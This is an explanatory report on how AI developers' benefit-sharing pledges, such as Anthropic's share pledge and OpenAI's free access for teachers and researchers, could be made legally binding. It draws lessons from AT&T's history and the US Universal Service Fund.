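# Making AI Companies' Benefit-Sharing Pledges Binding: Lessons from Universal Service Obligations

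## What AI companies have promised and what makes a promise binding

A benefit pledge is a company's public promise to share the gains from artificial intelligence (AI) with people outside the company, as money, shares or access to its systems. The largest AI developers have made many of these pledges and can change most of them themselves. Telephone, postal and broadband companies once made similar promises. Governments turned some of those into legal duties, with mixed results, and that record offers some guidance on how to make AI developers keep their pledges.

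Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund a month before its stock market debut. It began trading on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), which made the pledged stake worth about $75 billion. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). But Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had settled how its plans would work, how transparent they would be or who would choose the beneficiaries.

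### Money, shares and access

A money pledge names a sum, so anyone who can see the accounts can check whether it was kept. For example, Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $1 billion to grantmaking.

A share pledge gives away part of a company's ownership, so the pledge's value rises and falls with the company's. In the current example, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the 5% share pledge depends on stockholder approval, and the board has discretion over any later additions.

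In an access pledge, a company promises to supply the service itself, free, cheaply or to people who would otherwise go without. Companies often combine different kinds of pledge. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Corps, which places paid fellows with nonprofits, gives each of at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits. The grants total at least $4 million, but the credits are harder to value because Anthropic sets the price of what they buy.

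Access pledges are the AI pledges most similar to the old telephone promises. They have an unusual weakness, which is that a company can change what it gives away while keeping the wording almost the same. OpenAI's offers to teachers and scientists are examples.

OpenAI's *A free version of ChatGPT built for teachers* (2025) offers verified American school teachers a free ChatGPT workspace through June 2027. After that, the company "may adjust pricing", though it aims to keep the product affordable and promises advance notice of any change. In August 2026, OpenAI added 55 more school systems with over 100,000 staff (*Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts*).

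The offer to scientists changed within four months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promised 100,000 researchers free use of its "frontier models" through 2027. Each approved researcher could invite four collaborators, who counted toward the 100,000. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) described the award as a year of access roughly equal to the $200-a-month plan.

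On 16 November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* doubled the headline number to 200,000 and again promised "frontier models". But the new grants cover ChatGPT Plus, a much cheaper plan, for the researcher and up to two collaborators. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits the grants to 12 months, so one activated in late November 2026 expires by late November 2027. Plus cost $20 a month in January 2025, so at list prices the value of a seat fell from about $2,400 a year to about $240. People with earlier awards kept their old terms, so OpenAI arguably broke no promise, but nobody outside the company had a say in the change.

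Free tiers are an even looser commitment. They have no end date, but the company sets the usage limits and can tighten them. OpenAI's announcement for teachers mentions work with the education ministries of Estonia and Greece but includes no terms that either country could hold the company to.

### Sharing across borders

Most of these offers go to people in rich countries. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), set out how the gains could travel further. They distinguished three things to share:

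- development resources, meaning computing power, data, skilled staff and knowledge of how to train models
- access to finished AI systems, through cheaper or openly available models, government subsidies, or lower prices for some users
- financial proceeds, which companies could hand out themselves or a public body could collect and redistribute

Money and share pledges both fall under proceeds. Development resources depend more on governments, since export controls already limit where advanced chips can go.

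Each form has drawbacks. Cash is flexible, and Dennis and colleagues thought recipients might prefer it to goods of equal value, but shareholders have reason to resist giving it away. Access fits more easily with a developer's commercial interests, but it does little for people without electricity or an internet connection, and only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Wider access also puts capable systems within reach of people who would misuse them. If access pledges become binding, a rigid duty could oblige a company to keep supplying a system after discovering that it is dangerous.

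The authors also allowed that no duty may be needed, since market forces alone might spread AI quickly and make benefit sharing redundant. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were already available in most countries at the time. But many people in those countries may not be able to afford a paid plan. The authors calculated that a year's subscription at $20 a month came to at least 20% of average annual income per person in low-income countries.

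### The comparison with telephones and the post

A universal service obligation is a legal duty to offer a basic service to everyone in an area at an affordable or uniform price. The simplest example is the post, where a letter to a remote island needs the same stamp as a letter across a city, even though it costs far more to deliver. Without the obligation, a profit-seeking company would charge the islanders more or stop delivering to them. Because the obligation forbids this, somebody has to cover the loss. Often other customers do so by paying more than their own service costs, which is called a cross-subsidy. Some countries instead use a universal service fund, usually financed by a levy on operators.

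Telephone and postal companies are a useful comparison because they faced the problem AI developers say they want to solve, which is that a valuable service would reach some people late or never if access depended on price alone. In return for taking on the duty to serve those people, governments have given companies something they wanted, such as protection from rivals or permission for a merger. This exchange is called a regulatory bargain. The history of these bargains is also long enough to include failures.

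Universal service obligations are far from a perfect fit for AI. Distance raises the cost of providing a telephone line or delivering a letter, but it hardly affects the cost of answering a question typed into ChatGPT. The obstacle for AI is price relative to income, so a uniform price, which helps islanders get phone and mail service, would shut out much of the poorer world. Dennis and colleagues considered charging more in rich countries to pay for lower prices elsewhere, a form of cross-subsidy. They doubted this would be easy because users could disguise their location to get the lower price and some leading developers were reportedly already losing money.

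"Basic service" is also harder to define for AI than for telephones. A telephone line stayed much the same for decades, but OpenAI offered teachers GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and scientists GPT-5.6 eight months later. If a legal duty named a particular model, it would be out of date before most regulators had finished consulting on it, but if it named none, the company could supply a weak one.

### Six questions for any promise

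The same questions apply to a telephone company's promise and an AI developer's:

1. What exactly does the company owe?
2. To whom does it owe it?
3. What did the company receive in return?
4. Who pays?
5. Who can enforce the promise?
6. What happens if the company breaks it?

OpenAI's offer to teachers is clear about what the company owes and to whom. Verified school staff get a free workspace with listed features until a fixed date. The offer is weaker on its other terms. OpenAI received no licence or approval in exchange, though it may gain users who later pay, and it bears the cost itself. The offer names no penalty and no enforcer, meaning a person or body with the legal right to make the company perform. When the free period ends, a teacher's only protection is the promise of advance notice.

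### Why a public promise is usually not a contract

In American and English law, a promise becomes a contract only if its terms are definite enough for a court to apply and, normally, each side gives something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. A company that announces it will share its gains with humanity has asked for nothing in return, and nobody has entered into an agreement with it. Courts tend to treat such an announcement as a statement of intention rather than a contract.

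A public promise can still become a contract if it is specific enough. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised in English newspapers that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its flu remedy as directed and still caught influenza. It said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. Louisa Carlill used the product, fell ill and sued, and the Court of Appeal made the company pay. The advertisement specified a sum, who qualified and what they had to do, whereas the first principle in OpenAI's charter, "broadly distributed benefits", specifies none of these.

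Where there is no contract, a few other routes remain.

Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, American courts sometimes protect people who reasonably relied on a promise and lost by it. Suppose a school district cancelled a rival product because OpenAI had said ChatGPT would be free through June 2027, and OpenAI started charging in January. The district would have an argument, although a court might award only what it had lost by relying on the offer. Someone who had merely hoped for a share of AI wealth would have no such argument. English courts are stricter and mostly let people use reliance only to defend against a claim, not to bring one.

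Once a charity owns the money or shares, charity law requires its managers to use them for its stated purposes. In the United States, a state attorney general can usually sue if they do not. Members of the public generally cannot, because they lack standing, the right to bring such a claim. Charity law does not provide this protection if the assets never reach a charity, as when a company promises to do good with shares that it continues to control.

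Company law does little to make benefit-sharing pledges binding. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), this form lets a board pursue the interests of stockholders alongside those of people the company's conduct affects. But Anthropic has pointed out that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove or sue directors. The public has none of these rights, even though it is the intended beneficiary. The form also doesn't require any particular payment, and Dennis and colleagues noted that it does not oblige Anthropic to redistribute profits above any threshold.

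Consumer-protection law forbids companies from misleading their customers, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce it. It works best against statements that were false when the company made them, and is much harder to apply to a promise that the company made sincerely and later dropped.

The remaining route is to attach a condition to an approval. When a company needs a licence or permission for a merger, the regulator can ask for an undertaking, which is a formal, legally enforceable promise. This deals with several of the six questions, because the company has received something in return, the regulator is the enforcer, and the document can set out penalties. However, the regulator has most of its bargaining power before it signs, and the company keeps or breaks its promise afterwards.

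### How companies treated promises that nobody could enforce

The closest thing to a measurement of how often AI companies keep nonbinding promises covers a set of commitments, mostly about safety, that they made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody set up a system to monitor them.

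In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

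The average score was 53.3% and the median was 50%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

One commitment comes close to a benefit pledge. The companies promised to support AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, support training for students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology. The average score on this commitment was only 35%. Five companies scored zero, including Anthropic, which scored high on other commitments. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

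These figures measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company that kept its promise without disclosing it would score zero. Other choices raised the scores. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other conduct contradicted it. The paper also gives two different averages for the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the companies would have done without signing anything.

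The cost of keeping a promise also matters. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them sell the models. Large benefit pledges, by contrast, cost a company more as it succeeds. Dennis and colleagues warned that once profits passed a high threshold, the cost of sharing them could outweigh the goodwill earned by the promise. They thought companies would be more likely to pay if the commitment was legally binding from the start.

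## AT&T's promise of universal telephone service, 1907 to 1934

In the early 1900s, a business in Cleveland or Los Angeles often needed two telephones. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies began competing with the Bell system, the national group of telephone companies that American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) controlled. The rival networks did not connect, so a Bell customer could not call an independent company's customer. About 13% of users, mostly businesses, paid for both. Mueller (1997) calculated in *Universal Service*, a history of this competition, that from 1900 to 1915 at least 45% of American cities with more than 5,000 people had two unconnected networks.

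The duplication was annoying, but customers got a lot for their money. In Indianapolis, a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a competitor arrived, it could subscribe to both services for $94 a year and reach 21,000.

### Vail's programme

Theodore Vail, who returned as president of AT&T in 1907, wanted to end the duplication by eliminating the competition. He set out his programme in that year's annual report and summed it up as "one system, one policy, universal service". He repeated it in every report until 1914, and AT&T sent the reports to thousands of newspapers.

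Because a telephone is worth more when it reaches more people, Vail reasoned that two separate networks each sell a partial service. Connecting them would have solved this, but he objected that small companies would then profit from a network AT&T had paid to build. He also thought that only central control could keep equipment compatible across the country. He therefore favored a monopoly, and he accepted that the government would have to regulate its prices. *For Public Control*, a newspaper report of the time, quotes him telling shareholders that public regulation "has come to stay".

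Vail was much vaguer about what he offered the public than about what he wanted from it. In 1910 he wrote that "some sort of a connection" should be within everyone's reach, without naming a price or a date. In 1909 he had gone a little further, writing that a complete network would include unprofitable territory that "must be carried at the expense of the whole". But AT&T had already found a cheaper way to cover much of that territory than building there itself. In 1908, as Mueller recounts, it relaxed its licensing rules so that independents could serve remote places and connect to Bell's lines. No court could have measured whether Vail had kept his word, and the same is true of the "broadly distributed benefits" in OpenAI's charter.

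### The Kingsbury Commitment

By late 1913, AT&T's purchases of independent telephone companies had caused it serious legal and political trouble. The federal government had sued it in Oregon over its conduct in the Pacific Northwest, and officials had warned that a planned consolidation in Ohio would violate the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. Postmaster General Albert Burleson was helping two congressmen draft a bill to nationalise long-distance lines.

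On 19 December 1913, AT&T vice-president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the Attorney General and offered three concessions. President Wilson thanked the Attorney General for showing him the letter and was pleased that AT&T should "volunteer to adjust the business to the conditions of competition" (Wilson, 1913, *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*).

AT&T's first concession was to sell its stake in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* puts the stake at roughly 30%. AT&T sold it and lost the savings from running telephones and telegraphs together, but kept its local exchanges (the offices that switch calls), its long-distance lines and its equipment maker, Western Electric.

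AT&T also agreed to stop buying competing telephone companies. Broadband Breakfast describes this as a promise to stop whenever the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), then the federal telephone regulator, objected. Mueller describes a general ban, which fits better with AT&T's subsequent suspension of hundreds of negotiations. The ban left Bell competing with independent companies in 1,234 towns and cities.

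The last concession was the least valuable, although it sounded the most generous. AT&T agreed to open its long-distance lines to independent exchanges, but only for calls between exchanges more than 50 miles apart. About 95% of calls at the time covered shorter distances. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange, then pay the normal toll plus a surcharge of ten cents a call. State regulators who ordered similar connections usually set the surcharge at a third to a half of that amount. Independents' customers could call Bell's customers but could not receive calls from them. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted these terms.

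The independents also had no way to enforce the letter. Burt Hubbell, who ran the independent company in Buffalo, asked for connections that worked in both directions, and AT&T refused. He complained to the Justice Department, which did nothing.

AT&T's promises in the Oregon case were much firmer. In March 1914 it consented to the decree in *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon. The decree required AT&T's Pacific subsidiary to sell its shares in a long-distance rival within 90 days to a buyer the judge approved. In Seattle, Bell's operators had to connect callers to whichever long-distance company the caller chose, and the rival companies could station an employee to listen. Any party could bring a dispute back to the court. An independent in Seattle therefore had specific rights against AT&T, while Hubbell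 had only the company's general assurance.

### How consolidation resumed

Even the Oregon decree let Bell ask the court for permission to run Spokane's only exchange, if the city's authorities decided within three months that this would be better for the city. Federal officials soon applied the same thinking nationally. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* explains that the Attorney General reinterpreted the Kingsbury Commitment in 1914 to permit some local mergers. From 1917, AT&T could buy a competitor if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents. These swaps left AT&T no larger, but they ended competition in both places. The number of cities of more than 5,000 people with two networks fell from 293 at the start of 1914 to 147 four years later.

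Many customers wanted consolidation, so AT&T was not solely responsible for it. In 1916, Hubbell himself asked for permission to consolidate because Buffalo's subscribers were gradually moving to the larger network whatever he did. In 1917, 63% of Kentucky's voters approved exempting telephone mergers from the state constitution. Connecting the networks instead would have been expensive in some places. An engineer working for Los Angeles estimated that handling calls between its two networks would cost $500,000 to $600,000 a year, about a third of the companies' combined operating revenue.

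Still, AT&T had helped to narrow the choice. In 1912 the head of its Kentucky subsidiary wrote that both companies would have to keep operating "until the people there get tired of two systems" and agree to a merger with "fair rates". Mueller concluded that Bell held back the benefits of a connected network to win a monopoly and the higher prices that came with it.

*An Act To amend section 407 of the Transportation Act of 1920* (1921), usually called the Willis-Graham Act, let telephone companies ask the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to approve a merger. The ICC had to notify the governors of the affected states and hold a public hearing. If it found that the merger would benefit customers and be in the public interest, federal laws that would have prohibited the merger no longer applied to it. The states kept their existing powers over telephone companies.

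The Act is a single paragraph and imposes no duty to extend lines, hold down prices or connect the remaining rivals. Graham, one of its sponsors, openly accepted that a single system might come "at an advanced rate". AT&T had promised a universal network and received protection from antitrust law, but nobody had written down which households it would serve or what they would pay.

State regulators also protected existing telephone companies from competition. In Ohio, a company with the village government's support asked to open a cheaper telephone service in New Washington. The state commission refused because it preferred one regulated company to several competing ones. An AI developer today could similarly offer cheap access for everyone in return for licensing rules that few competitors could meet. If the government wanted particular prices or coverage, it would need to require them in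 the same law as the licensing rules.

### The Communications Act of 1934

The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and gave it the ICC's powers over telephones, which the ICC had barely used. One of Congress's stated purposes was to make a rapid and efficient communication service available, "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States", at reasonable charges. Others included national defence and the safety of life and property.

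The binding language comes later in the Act. Section 201 required every interstate telephone company to provide service "upon reasonable request" and to charge "just and reasonable" prices. Companies had to publish their prices and could not discriminate unreasonably between customers. The FCC could suspend a new price, hold a hearing and set a different one. It could also order a company to extend its lines. Anyone harmed by a violation could complain to the FCC or sue for damages in federal court.

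These provisions were much stronger than anything Vail had offered. The company owed a duty, customers could invoke it, and a regulator could enforce it. But the Act did not define an affordable price for poor households or require a telephone in every home. It also applied only to interstate and foreign service, and less than 2% of telephone traffic then crossed a state line. Local service remained under state law, and state regulators had already begun requiring companies to provide service and preventing them from abandoning unprofitable areas.

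Congress also left the earlier bargain in place. The Act carried over the 1921 merger exemption almost word for word, according to the copy that DINF (1997), a disability information site, posted online.

### What "universal service" meant

According to the traditional account, Vail had the idea of affordable telephones for all, Congress made it law in 1934, and a regulated monopoly achieved it by using profitable services to subsidise the rest. Just before AT&T's break-up in 1984, about 92% of American households had a telephone.

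Mueller thinks nearly all of this is wrong. He argues that "universal service" originally meant joining existing users in one network under one company, and that subsidising a telephone in every home was a separate policy that came decades later. The phrase does not appear in the 1934 Act, and he found no discussion in the congressional record of how many people lacked a telephone. Sam Rayburn, who sponsored the bill in the House, said it did not change existing law apart from transferring powers to the FCC. The FCC did not act as if it had a mandate to subsidise local service. It spent its first decade cutting long-distance prices, and in 1950 it opposed a plan to make long-distance callers pay more of the cost of local networks.

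In Mueller's account, AT&T gave the phrase "universal service" its new meaning in the 1970s, when it again faced competitors. Its chief executive, John DeButts, defended regulated monopoly in a 1973 speech to state regulators. Two years later Eugene Rostow, a former government adviser whom AT&T had hired, told Congress that the 1934 Act had called for a monopoly devoted to universal service.

The ownership figures support much of Mueller's argument. By 1920, before most of the regulation and all of the large subsidies, about 30% of households had a telephone. The share was higher on farms, at 38.7%, even though Bell had built mainly for city businesses when it had a monopoly. In Iowa, where independents had been strong, 86% of farms had a telephone. Mueller estimates that about 80% of all households had telephones by 1965, when the large subsidies began, so those subsidies cannot have caused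 the growth up to that point.

It is harder to show that competition caused the early growth. Farm telephone ownership differed between states, and was only 6% in South Carolina in 1920. In Mueller's own analysis, the value of farms explains 29% of this variation, while competition, measured by the independents' market share, explains 13%. The United States had 8.8 telephones per 100 people in 1912 and Europe had 0.7, but the two differed in many ways besides competition.

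AT&T published its own comparison in 1909. Cities with competing networks had 10.43 telephones per 100 people, after a deduction for customers who had two, and cities with only Bell had 9.77, a gap of 7%. But AT&T had an interest in finding a small gap, and the cities with only Bell were about 50% larger. Bell may also have expanded faster in those cities to keep competitors out, which would make the comparison understate the effect of competition.

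Mueller is persuasive about what the 1934 Act did and when the subsidies began, but less so in arguing that competition would have made service universal. The share of farms with telephones fell to about 25% by 1940, after competition had ended but also after years of agricultural depression. Vail's remark about carrying unprofitable territory suggests that the idea of a cross-subsidy long predated the policy.

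### How the monopoly paid for cheap local service

A household uses the same telephone line for local and long-distance calls, so there is no obvious way to divide the line's cost between them. Regulators could decide how much of the cost long-distance callers should cover, and from the 1950s they increasingly used this power to keep local bills down.

Suppose a telephone line costs $100 a year and its owner spends 5% of their calling time on interstate calls. If the cost were divided by minutes, interstate prices would cover $5, and local and other in-state charges would cover $95. In 1970, regulators adopted a formula called the Ozark Plan, which in effect counted each interstate minute three times. Interstate prices would then cover about $15, and in-state charges would fall to about $85.

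Long-distance calls were becoming much cheaper to carry while the labour costs of local service were rising. Regulators could therefore hold down local bills by letting long-distance prices fall more slowly than costs, which had obvious political appeal. In 1980 dollars, the average monthly charge for a home telephone fell from $14.70 in 1965 to $8.60 in 1980. Much of the benefit went to people who would have kept their telephones anyway.

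AT&T could use long-distance revenue to keep local service cheap only while callers had no other long-distance carrier. In 1975 a competitor, MCI, began offering ordinary dialled long-distance calls through a service called Execunet. It rented local business lines from Bell at the normal subsidised prices and carried calls between cities on its own network. MCI's prices did not have to cover a share of local costs, so it could undercut AT&T even if it was no more efficient. Each customer who switched to MCI reduced the revenue available to subsidise local service.

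The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against AT&T in 1974. American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection* (1985) records that the company announced its own break-up on 8 January 1982 and carried it out on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept the long-distance business and its surplus, while separate regional companies took over the local networks and the cost of cheap local service. Regulators made long-distance carriers pay the regional companies for access to local customers, and in 1996 Congress required an explicit system of subsidies.

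## The American Universal Service Fund since 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to the kind of competition that MCI had brought to long-distance calls. Hidden cross-subsidies work well only without such competition, as the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in 1999. Congress therefore told the FCC to replace them with an open subsidy, the Universal Service Fund, which telephone companies pay into.

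### What section 254 requires

Section 254 of the Act requires the FCC to follow a list of principles, none of which specifies a price, a speed or a date. Services should be good and affordable. People in rural areas or on low incomes should have services "reasonably comparable" to those in cities, at comparable prices (text from OpenJurist). Schools, libraries and health-care providers should have access to advanced services. Contributions should be equitable, and support should be "specific, predictable and sufficient".

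Congress also did not fix the level of service. It defined universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" that the FCC revises periodically, a definition Judge Clement (2026) quoted in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission*. The FCC must consider whether a service is essential to education, health or safety, whether a substantial majority of households already buy it, whether companies are installing it in public networks, and whether supporting it is in the public interest. A regulator could apply this method to an AI access duty, raising the minimum to match what most paying customers use.

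The definition still excluded broadband, because it covers only "telecommunications services" and the FCC had classified broadband as an "information service". In 2011 the FCC got around this by funding companies' voice service only if they also offered broadband.

Interstate carriers must pay into the fund, but drawing money from it is optional. A company that wants support must become an "eligible telecommunications carrier", usually by applying to a state regulator. It must offer and advertise the supported services throughout a defined area, and it may spend the money only for the purpose the FCC specified. Under this regulatory bargain, the company accepts these obligations in return for money rather than protection from competitors.

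### The four programmes

The fund spends about $8 billion a year. The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) gives the fund's projected demand for that quarter.

| Programme | What it pays for | Projected demand, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High Cost | Payments to carriers that serve rural and other expensive areas | $1,102.5 million |
| E-Rate | Discounts on communications services for schools and libraries | $666.3 million |
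| Lifeline | A discount for low-income households, usually $9.25 a month | $263.7 million |
| Rural Health Care | Connections for rural hospitals and clinics at roughly city prices | $178.8 million |

Half of the demand on the Fund comes from the High Cost programme, which pays companies according to where they operate, regardless of their customers' incomes. Lifeline, the only programme that selects households by income, accounts for 12%. Lifeline is the closer model for AI, where the main obstacle is price relative to income.

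### How the levy works

Each company that sells interstate or international calls pays a percentage of its revenue from them. The FCC resets this percentage, called the contribution factor, every quarter. The Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a nonprofit that the FCC created in 1997, estimates how much money the programmes need, bills the companies and distributes the proceeds.

If R is the amount the fund must raise and T is the companies' total projected revenue from these calls, the formula is:

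contribution factor = R ÷ (0.99 × (T − R))

The FCC subtracts R because companies recover the levy from their customers, and those payments count as revenue. Without the subtraction, customers would pay a levy on the levy. The 0.99 allows for the 1% of contributions expected to go uncollected. For July to September 2026, R was $2.003 billion and T was $7.222 billion. The result was 38.77%, which the FCC rounded up to 38.8%.

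USAC makes a matching correction to each company's bill. Suppose a company charged its customers $100 for interstate calls that summer and added a $38.80 surcharge. It would report $138.80 in revenue and, after USAC's correction, owe about 28% of that, or $38.89, which the surcharge covers almost exactly. The FCC also forbids companies to add a profit margin, so the surcharge rate cannot exceed the contribution factor.

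The latest factor is much higher. USAC announced in November 2026 that the FCC had proposed 48.3% for January to March 2027. The FCC (2025) put the average monthly price of a fixed telephone service in cities at $33.99 for 2026. If the service runs over the internet, the company can use the FCC's standard assumption that 64.9% of the revenue is interstate. A customer's monthly charge then works out as follows:

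- price of the telephone service: $33.99
- interstate share, at 64.9%: $22.06
- universal service charge, at 48.3% of $22.06: $10.65

A mobile customer would usually pay less. Suppose a company sells a $50 plan and attributes $10 of the price to calls and $40 to data. The FCC's standard interstate share for mobile calls is 37.1%, so $3.71 of the $10 counts as interstate, and the charge on that amount is $1.79. The $40 for data adds nothing to the charge.

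### Why the rate climbed

In 2000 the contribution factor was below 6%, and the levy applied to nearly $20 billion of revenue a quarter. Since then people have moved their calls and messages to mobile data and internet apps, and the levy does not apply to revenue from these services. Companies that sell calls and data together also have a reason to attribute more of the price to data. The fund's costs have not shrunk, and it now supports broadband much more than voice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025). Telephone customers therefore pay for internet networks whose subscribers contribute nothing through their internet bills.

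The formula makes the factor rise faster than revenue falls. In the summer of 2026, the fund needed a factor of 38.8% to raise $2.003 billion. If revenue had been twice as high, 16.3% would have been enough, so halving the revenue multiplies the factor by about 2.4. If revenue fell another 10%, the factor would rise to 45%.

Some of the recent increase comes from the end of a temporary measure. In *Inside the race to rewrite the USF before phone bills explode*, Randall (2026) reported an analyst's forecast that the factor would be 42.3% in the summer quarter. The FCC kept it lower by using $125 million of unspent E-Rate money, without which the formula gives exactly 42.3%. The factor then reached 42.0% in the autumn (USAC, *Announcements*, 2026) before jumping to 48.3%.

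The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, complains that low-income mobile callers subsidise broadband for "wealthy ranchers". The example is partisan, but the formula allows it, because the levy depends on which service people buy rather than what they earn. A levy on AI developers could have the same problem if it covered only chatbot subscriptions. Companies could move their revenue to advertising or business software with AI built in, and the remaining subscribers would pay a rising rate.

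### What the subsidies achieved

A subsidy extends service to a household only if that household would otherwise have gone without it. Lifeline's usual discount is $111 a year. If one recipient in ten would have no telephone without the discount, the programme spends $1,110 a year for each household it adds, because the other nine discounts go to people who would have paid anyway. The share of recipients who would otherwise have no telephone is therefore the most important number to know about Lifeline, and one of the hardest to measure.

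*Estimating the Impact of Low-Income Universal Service Programs* (Ackerberg, DeRemer and colleagues, 2014) used household census records to compare telephone ownership among poor households in places with different subsidised prices. Prices might be low for reasons connected to local demand, so the study used statistical methods designed to isolate the effect of price. It examined Lifeline's monthly discount and Link Up, a one-off discount on getting connected. The subsidies raised telephone ownership, and Link Up did so at a lower cost for each household added. This makes sense because less of Link Up's money goes to people who already have a telephone and don't need a new connection.

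The FCC had already abolished Link Up outside tribal lands in 2012, partly because some mobile companies seemed to be charging activation fees just to claim the subsidy. That may have been right, but it ended the more efficient subsidy and kept the less efficient one, Lifeline. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the FCC had not evaluated how well Lifeline was meeting its goals. The GAO pointed to research suggesting that many poor households would buy telephone service without the discount.

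E-Rate increased internet access in schools, but there is less evidence that it improved learning. In *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, Goolsbee and Guryan (2006) followed every public school in California from 1996 to 2000. E-Rate began in 1998 and gave schools discounts of 20% to 90%, with larger discounts for schools that had more poor pupils, so the researchers could compare how much schools with different discounts increased their internet connections. They estimated that by 2000 California had about two-thirds more classrooms with internet access than it would have had without the subsidy, but they found no measurable effect on test scores.

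Two years is a short time for the internet to change test scores, and many teachers in 2000 were still learning how to use it. In *The Educational Impact of Broadband Subsidies for Schools under E-Rate*, Hazlett, Schwall and Wallsten (2019) studied North Carolina high schools over a longer period, from 2000 to 2013, and also found no evidence that the subsidies raised scores. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers could similarly be widely used with no measurable gain for pupils, and a pledge judged by the number of accounts would still look successful.

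### Payments that rewarded high costs

For years the High Cost programme paid small rural telephone companies according to what they spent. The FCC let them recover their expenses and earn an 11.25% return on their investment. A company that put an extra $1 million into its network could claim $112,500 a year in profit on top of its costs, even if a cheaper design would have worked as well.

If a mobile company entered a rural area to compete with the existing telephone company, the fund paid it the same amount per line as the existing company, whatever the mobile company's own costs were. The fund also paid several companies to cover the same place. Support for these new competitors rose from less than $20 million in 2001 to more than $1 billion in 2007.

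Sandwich Isles Communications is the best-known case of abuse. It served a few thousand customers on the Hawaiian home lands, which the state holds in trust for Native Hawaiians. In 2015 a jury convicted Albert Hee, who controlled the company, of tax crimes. He had used the business to pay for personal expenses, including massages and his children's college tuition. The FCC suspended the company's support that year. In 2016 it ordered the company to repay $27.3 million and proposed fines of $49.6 million. By then the fund had been paying Sandwich Isles for more than a decade, and the criminal case had come from tax investigators rather than the FCC.

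The FCC had begun to change the incentives in 2011, when some households' telephone lines were costing the fund more than $20,000 a year. It capped support at $250 per line per month, gave the programme an annual budget of $4.5 billion and phased out the matching payments to competitors. In 2016 it began lowering the permitted return to 9.75%. It also offered small companies fixed payments based on a model of what an efficient network would cost, so a company that spent less could keep the savings.

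Fixed payments create the opposite temptation, to take the money and build too little. Under the 2011 reforms, large telephone companies accepted about $1.5 billion a year to bring broadband to around 3.6 million rural homes and businesses. Manda, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2024) checked the results in *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund in Addressing US Internet Access Inequities*. They entered more than 500,000 addresses into four companies' websites to see what service the companies offered at each one. On average, the companies served only about 55% of the addresses, and only about a third had an offer that met the FCC's speed and price conditions.

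A company's website can be wrong about a particular house, so these figures may understate coverage somewhat. But the gap is very large, and the companies had told USAC which addresses they served. A binding access pledge for an AI developer should give outsiders a way to run this kind of test.

### False Lifeline claims

Lifeline changed substantially when the FCC let prepaid mobile companies join. They could give a customer a free telephone and a small number of minutes and keep the monthly subsidy as payment. This helped poor people who could not afford a landline. But the companies checked eligibility themselves and earned money for each person they approved, and some signed up customers who did not qualify. Lifeline's annual cost rose from about $800 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2012.

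In 2012 the FCC ordered a national database to catch people receiving several subsidies and required every customer to confirm their eligibility each year. Costs fell, but the companies still did most of the checking. In 2017 the GAO compared the records of 3.5 million subscribers with lists of people in qualifying benefit programmes, such as food assistance. It could not confirm the eligibility of 36% of them. Some of those people may have qualified in ways the lists missed, so this is not a fraud rate, but it does show that the companies' checks were unreliable. The FCC has since moved eligibility decisions to the National Verifier, a central system that USAC runs.

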